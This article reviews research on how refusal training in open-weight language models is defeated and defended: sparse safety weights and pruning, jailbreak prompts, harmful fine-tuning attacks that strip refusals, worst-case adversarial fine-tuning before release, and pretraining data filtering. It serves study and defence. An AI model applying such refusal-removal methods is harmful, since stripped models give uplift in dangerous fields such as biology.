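Researchers had already suspected that safety training leaves knowledge in place. In a 2023 paper quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, Jain and colleagues argued that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model keeps, and that a little more training revives them. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues found that a small model trained to avoid toxic text still had the components that produced it but had learned to bypass them. The OLMo 3 results suggest that later training can do more than add a wrapper,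 since harmful answers became much easier to prune away after preference optimization.

### From few weights to brittle refusals

Wei and colleagues suggested that sparsity may explain why refusals are brittle. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko go further and call safety alignment "highly fragile due to the sparse nature" of its mechanisms. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Refusal depends on a small share of the model's weights.
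2. Other abilities don't, which is why they are harder to break.
3. Jailbreaks and fine-tuning work by disabling those few weights.
4. Refusal is therefore easy to defeat because it is sparse.

The pruning studies support the claim that refusal depends on few weights, at least in the sense that removing a small set is enough to remove refusal. Different searches select different sets, so it is misleading to speak of "the" small share of weights, but the argument could still hold.

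It is much less clear that other abilities are different. Yu and colleagues discovered "super weights", individual weights whose removal wrecks a model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the published super weights to zero in five models, and all five collapsed. OLMo-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.6 to 42,024. Its accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, which is another reason not to rely on multiple-choice tests to detect damage. In the smaller OLMo-1B, accuracy fell to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

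Zeroing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues infer that not all models depend on super weights in this way. But a super weight need not be among a model's largest weights, so their search may have missed some.

The ability to write coherent text can thus depend on far fewer weights than refusal does, yet ordinary prompts and fine-tuning don't destroy it. Sparsity alone therefore can't explain why refusal is brittle. It may matter more that refusal can be separated from the model's other abilities. An attacker who removes the right safety weights still has a working model, while removing a super weight makes the model useless.

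The weights an ability depends on also aren't necessarily the best ones to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights in the OLMo models, accuracy dropped to the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix, OLMo-1B's accuracy rose from 61% to 64%. Similarly, fine-tuning could affect whether a model refuses without mainly changing the weights that pruning identifies.

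The weakest step in the argument is the claim that jailbreaks work by disabling the few critical weights, since most jailbreaks are prompts, which don't change any weights. A prompt could still make the critical components less active, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* reports some evidence of this. For each prompt, the researchers added up the safety scores of the eight highest-scoring attention heads. Jailbreak prompts consistently gave lower totals than the same requests asked plainly, and different jailbreaks weakened different heads.

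However, the scores measure how far a head's output points along the refusal direction, and activity along that direction is likely to fall whenever a jailbreak succeeds, whatever the cause. A prompt that keeps earlier layers from detecting the harmful intent would lower the same heads' scores. The total for the top eight heads could also fall in a model that spread refusal over hundreds of heads.

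The first few tokens of a response explain why fine-tuning removes safety training so easily better than the number of weights does. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples in batches of 64. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, when the model had seen each example about four times. The loss and its gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there.

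They then tested whether protecting those tokens would preserve refusal. Their method multiplies the usual training signal for each token y_t by

w_t = 2σ( β_t [ log p₀(y_t) − log p(y_t) ] )

where p₀ is the probability under the original chat model, p is the probability under the model in training, and σ is the function used in preference optimization. Suppose training has made a token ten times more probable than it was. With β = 2, w is about 0.02, so the token's probability barely rises any further. With β = 0.1, w is about 0.89 and learning continues almost as usual. The researchers used β = 2 for the second to fifth tokens, 0.5 for the first, and 0.1 for the rest.

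With this constraint, fine-tuning on the harmful examples raised the attack success rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. Using 0.1 for every token gave a rate of 86.2%, so nearly all of the reduction came from protecting the early tokens. Using 2 for every token kept the rate at 0.5% but prevented useful learning. A model trained this way on school mathematics solved 2.1% of the problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

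Refusal survived in this experiment even though fine-tuning could change any weight, whereas Wei and colleagues froze many weights and found that refusal was still lost. The two experiments used different training data, but together they suggest that preserving refusal depends more on which output probabilities change than on which weights change. Like freezing, though, this method only helps a company that runs the fine-tuning itself.

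No study found so far tests, across many models, whether those whose refusals depend on the smallest share of parameters are also the easiest to jailbreak or fine-tune out of refusing. Such a study would have to account for the amount of safety training each model received, which could affect both sparsity and resistance to attack. Without that evidence, a developer can't use sparsity to predict how well a model will resist attack.

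### Deciding whether to release the weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights should assume that someone will remove its refusals. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in September 2026 that a start-up called Abliteration had launched a version of GLM-5.3 with the built-in refusals removed (*AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型*). The Chinese company Z.ai had released the original only the month before. Abliteration says its version keeps the original's reasoning and programming abilities.

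Testing how often the released model refuses is therefore of limited use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead played the part of an attacker before releasing gpt-oss-120b. This attacker had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they used specialist data and a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 competition-style hacking challenges.

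On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model did better than human experts. Testing only the released model would not have revealed this ability. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The cybersecurity training made little difference, partly because the model had never refused those tasks.

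OpenAI compared the results with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In tests run with an outside group, SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold even after this fine-tuning. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

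Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, since their training data were limited and real attackers might find better methods. They also warn against considering only the risk that each release adds. A series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming to add much risk.

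Thinking Machines Lab took a similar approach to releasing two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, as it explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case abilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether the model might make dangerous abilities easier to use without extending them. For more capable models, it proposes widening access in stages, starting, for example, with a monitored service.

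In the United States, such testing is up to the developer. In August 2026, the government introduced a voluntary scheme for safety checks before release, but 商傳媒 reports that it does not cover open models.

### When the base model is already public

Removing refusals arguably adds little if the developer has also published the base model, which never had safety training. Qi and colleagues used the same requests and judge throughout, so their results allow a rough check. Fine-tuning on harmful examples brought Gemma's chat model to an attack success rate of 81.6%, slightly below the base model's 85.4%. Llama 2's chat model reached 88.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 68.6% for its base model. By this measure, an attacker gained nothing with Gemma and about 20 points with Llama 2, and could probably have closed that gap by fine-tuning Llama 2's base model instead.

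The objection is weaker for models that gain much of their ability after pretraining. gpt-oss had extensive reinforcement learning before its release, and the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined could not have afforded to repeat it. Removing refusals from such a model gives an attacker the benefit of all that training at little cost. The attacker's gain therefore depends on how much better the finished model is than its base version at the dangerous task, which a harmful-answer rate does not measure.

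The objection also applies only to people who are willing to modify a model or work with an awkward base model. Refusals still affect what everyone else gets from the chat model. But if the base model is dangerous, better refusal training won't solve the problem, and the developer has to change what the model learns in pretraining.

### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never learns dangerous material can resist tampering. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. The milder one used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

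The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology but not noticeably worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the models still resisted relearning the material. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not affect the filtered models.

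This is a modest barrier in absolute terms, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to assemble the data, and note that the collection they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Adding circuit breakers helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with dangerous information in the prompt.

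Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. This gave a better trade-off between removing the unwanted ability and keeping the others, and it worked better in larger models. They caution that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn from the few examples the filter misses.

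*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) does more than leave unwanted text out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting documents from the unwanted field. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in and counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needs to make each model match an unfiltered one. The table gives the results for models with about one billion weights.

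| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Filtering plus suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the attacker do 20 times as much work as filtering alone, but only 3 times as much in the smallest model tested, which had 113 million weights. The side effects were mainly in biology, the field closest to medicine. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining.

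Surprisingly, 0.10 million tokens undid filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's study, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 300 million. This is probably mostly because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi count tokens until the filtered model predicts medical text as well as the unfiltered one, and a model could make much of that improvement by picking up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested specialised facts, which a model has to learn one by one.

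Reducing the amount of dangerous text may do much less than removing it. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way, and found no clear difference in their biology ability.

Developers of biological models also rely on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, exclude viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some potentially dangerous abilities, but without an unfiltered version for comparison, nobody can tell how much protection the filtering gave.

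Filtering training data seems to work against dangerous knowledge but not against willingness to cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a biological weapon, and that those facts come from a small share of its training documents. Writing abuse or agreeing to a harmful request needs no such facts, so there is no small set of documents to remove.
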